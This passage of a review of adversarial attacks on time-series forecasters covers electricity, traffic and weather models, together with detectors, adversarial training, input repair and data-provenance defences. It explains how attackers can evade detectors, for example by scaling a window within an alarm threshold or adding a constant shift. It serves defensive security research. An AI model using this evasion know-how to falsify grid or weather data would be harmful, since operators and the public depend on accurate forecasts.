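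For a purely linear forecaster, the exact limit on how far a perturbation can move the forecast can be calculated without adding noise. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* derives this limit for a simplified version of Spacetime, a forecaster built from linear dynamical systems. If the forecast is Hu for an input u, a perturbation with an L2 size of 1 can move it by at most the largest singular value of H. In the earlier example with three inputs and two future steps, this value is 0.86, and the perturbation that achieves it moves both steps in the same direction. The smallest singular value, which corresponds to moving them in opposite directions, is 0.12.

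The derivation also gives a reason to avoid unstable models. If the part of the model that reads the past is unstable, the effect of a perturbation can grow exponentially with the length of the look-back window. The effect can also grow exponentially with the length of the forecast horizon if the part that produces the forecast is unstable.

### Training against an attacker who has to evade a detector

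The same paper constrains the attacker with a detector instead of a perturbation budget. The attacker may change the input by any amount that keeps the detector below its threshold. The developer trains Spacetime on the resulting attacks, which are untargeted and assume white-box access to both the model and the detector.

The main experiment forecasts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead and compares two detectors. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and it raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The second raises an alarm if new readings differ too much from earlier forecasts of them.

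| Training attack limited by | Mean size of attack | Error under attack | Error ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Forecast differences | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Fixed budget | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

The paper concludes from the last column that training with the autoencoder makes the model about 10 per cent more robust than training with a fixed budget. The error under attack matters more to an operator, and it is highest with the autoencoder because that detector lets the largest attacks through.

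The table also lacks the error of the original model under the same attacks. Tests on three other datasets do include it:

| Data | Error without attack, before → after training | Error under attack, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 |
| Births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 |

Only the traffic results show a clear gain in robustness, and it is small. On the river data, the trained model is more accurate overall, but the attack now adds 2.75 to its error instead of 1.44. On the births data, the attack had almost no effect to begin with.

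The paper's second attack does not need the forecaster at all. If a model is roughly linear, multiplying every reading by 1.1 raises the forecast by about 10 per cent. The attacker therefore scales the whole window by just enough to keep the forecast error below the alarm threshold T, using a factor of up to

1 ± T / ‖y‖₂,

where y is the true future. If the next 12 values are 700 kilowatts each and the threshold is 400, the factor can be as high as 1.16.

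Against the detector based on forecast differences, the scaling attack caused 1.4 to 3.8 times as much error as PGD on the three datasets. This comparison overstates its advantage, because PGD took very small steps. On the births data, with a threshold of 4,500, PGD raised the error by only 0.4, far less than the detector would have allowed. On the electricity data, the scaling attack did about as much damage as PGD with small or moderate steps.

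The scaling attack also assumes that the attacker knows the true future values, though a decent forecast of them might be enough. The paper leaves targeted attacks to future work, but an attacker who scales the readings already chooses whether the forecast goes up or down.

### Comparing forecasts from parts of the input

Detectors do not have to change the forecasting model, which makes them attractive for commercial models that customers cannot retrain. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, use the fact that pretrained forecasters accept inputs of any length. Their detector works as follows:

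1. Split the input into shorter series, for example the odd and the even readings.
2. Forecast from each of them separately.
3. Measure how similar the forecasts are, usually by their correlation.
4. Reject the input if the similarity is below a threshold set on clean data.

A perturbation computed for the full window usually stops working when half the readings are missing, so the forecasts from the full and partial windows differ. The main tests used DGA, the query-based attack whose formal target is white noise, on three energy datasets.

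| Forecaster | Clean inputs rejected | Attacked inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
| Time-LLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9% | 0–1.9% |

Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. One result of 3.0 per cent means 2 of 66 attacks got through, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Ma and colleagues point out that about 30 per cent of the attacks that escaped detection did no harm. Others did a lot of harm, including one on TimesFM that tripled the error from 0.41 to 1.25.

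A further test used white-box attacks on TimesFM with a target of zero at every step. PGD raised the error from 0.257 to 0.665, and the detector missed at most 1 per cent of the attacks. The target served only to make the forecast inaccurate, so the test does not show how well the detector would catch an attacker who wants a believable curve.

The test labelled adaptive also did not use an attack designed to beat the detector. The attacker altered only 40 per cent of the readings, and the detector caught these attacks slightly more often than the ordinary ones. An attacker who knew how the detector worked would look for a perturbation that brings the full forecast and all the partial forecasts close to the same target. Ma and colleagues argue that the operator can choose the split at random, but their split stays fixed once chosen, and an attacker could optimise over many possible splits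 at once.

An attacker should also be able to evade the detector with a much simpler attack, adding the same constant to every reading. In a model that standardises each window, all the partial forecasts shift by that constant, and the differences and correlations between them do not change, so the detector cannot pick up the attack, however large the shift. Scaling the whole window has a similar effect. These changes of level and swing are the easiest to maintain from one forecast to the next.

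### Learning to recognise attacks, and repairing the input

Shi and colleagues trained a detector on clean and attacked electricity data. Six small models in the detector each use one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part. A seventh combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the input. The researchers trained all seven models together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks and false alarms.

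The best version of the detector had an F1 score between 0.92 and 1.00 on three datasets and two attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks the detector catches). Versions built around TimesFM scored only about 0.78 on two of the datasets under the DGA attack.

These scores need a baseline, because a detector can have high recall while barely distinguishing attacked inputs from clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, as on Shi and colleagues' electricity data, a detector that rejects every input has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. One that catches every attack but rejects half of the clean inputs has a precision of 0.67.

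Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in a balanced test. In a separate comparison, the best version had a recall of 0.962 and rejected 2.2 per cent of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be real, and with hourly forecasts the operator would see a false alarm roughly every two days. An ordinary supervised network did almost as well in this comparison, with an F1 score of 0.951 against 0.965, so the reinforcement learning contributes little.

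After an alarm, the system tries to repair the input. It finds a similar window in the same customer's clean history, uses it to set how strongly to suppress fine detail, and forecasts from the smoothed input. This reduced the squared distance between the altered and clean inputs by 35 to 83 per cent. Forecasts from TimesFM moved 9 to 45 per cent closer to the forecasts from clean data, and those from Time-LLM moved 39 to 89 per cent closer.

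The repaired inputs were still far from clean. Shi and colleagues divide the squared distance from the clean window by that window's variance, so a flat line at the window's mean would score 1. On regional demand data attacked with DGA, the repair lowered the average score from 2.42 to 1.58. The flat line would have been a better repair by this measure, although a few windows with little variation may dominate the average.

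Repair is also least reliable when demand is unusual. For rare events, the improvement fell to 29 per cent, and almost one repair in ten made the forecast worse. For 45 per cent of these windows, the system made no repair and used a simple persistence forecast instead. An attacker who cannot control the forecast might therefore still deprive the operator of an accurate one during a heat wave.

The threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. The experiments do not test this assumption, because the training and test data come from the same two standard attacks. Smoothing away fine detail should help against an attack like FABLE, which hides most of its perturbation in that detail, but it would not remove a change in the series' overall level.

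Shi and colleagues check the logs of the grid's control equipment with a separate auditor, a language model that must cite the log lines behind every alarm. In a simulated power grid, it caught 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms in 30 days. It found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands, but only two of the four that falsified measurements, the type of attack closest to one on a forecaster's inputs.

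### Looking for false weather observations

Detection is harder for weather models, whose inputs are already noisy. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether their attack on GenCast could be detected under theoretically ideal conditions, and the detection rate stayed below 3.1 per cent, about the same as rejecting three inputs in every 100 at random.

Checking the amount of noise does not work because the attack raises it by at most 0.25 per cent, which is less than its normal variation. By a rough calculation, if the errors in all 65,160 grid cells were independent, an estimate of their standard deviation would vary by about 0.28 per cent from one analysis to the next. Errors in neighbouring cells are related, so the real variation is larger.

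The pattern of a perturbation may be a better sign of an attack than its size. Deng and colleagues judge how realistic an altered weather map is by the correlations between neighbouring places and between successive times. A weather centre could monitor the same correlations. But FABLE is designed to preserve both, and any attacker who knows which statistics the centre checks can include a penalty in the attack's objective for changing them.

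### Checking the forecast against physics and other data

An operator can also compare the forecast with one made by a different method. For the German wind power model, even a standard power curve would expose the attack on the ordinary CNN, because the forecast changed much more than the altered wind data could explain. An attacker could avoid detection only by aiming for a much smaller change in the forecast. The check would not help with the wind farm LSTM, because its response to false wind speeds is physically plausible.

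Weather centres such as ECMWF, which runs learned and physics-based ensembles side by side, can readily compare the two sets of forecasts for signs of an attack. The forecasts would disagree, however, only if the attack exploited a defect in the learned model rather than a real sensitivity of the atmosphere.

Forecasters would look for confirmation if a model predicted a hurricane over London, but a check that starts only after an alarming forecast would miss an attack that hides a real hurricane, because the forecast would show an ordinary quiet day. The centre would have to compare the models everywhere and at all times, and investigate every place where either predicts extreme weather. This would produce many false alarms, since models often disagree about storms several days ahead even when neither has been attacked.

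Imgrund and colleagues conclude that weather centres should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data. ECMWF and NOAA have since put such models into operation. Complete trust would be difficult because about 90 per cent of the data comes from satellites, which are operated by many countries with partly conflicting interests. Digital signatures would prevent outsiders from altering the data in transit, but they would not stop an insider, a hacker who controls the ground station, or a government that falsifies its own satellite's readings.

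Electricity forecasters depend on a similar mix of smart meters, sensors and outside suppliers, but they have a simple defence, which is to store each reading when it first arrives and refuse later changes. An attacker then has to use the same false value in every forecast that includes that reading, a restriction that made attacks much weaker in the earlier traffic experiment. Unlike most detectors, this restriction still limits an attacker who knows about it. The defence does not work for weather forecasts used as inputs, because the weather service legitimately revises them with every run.
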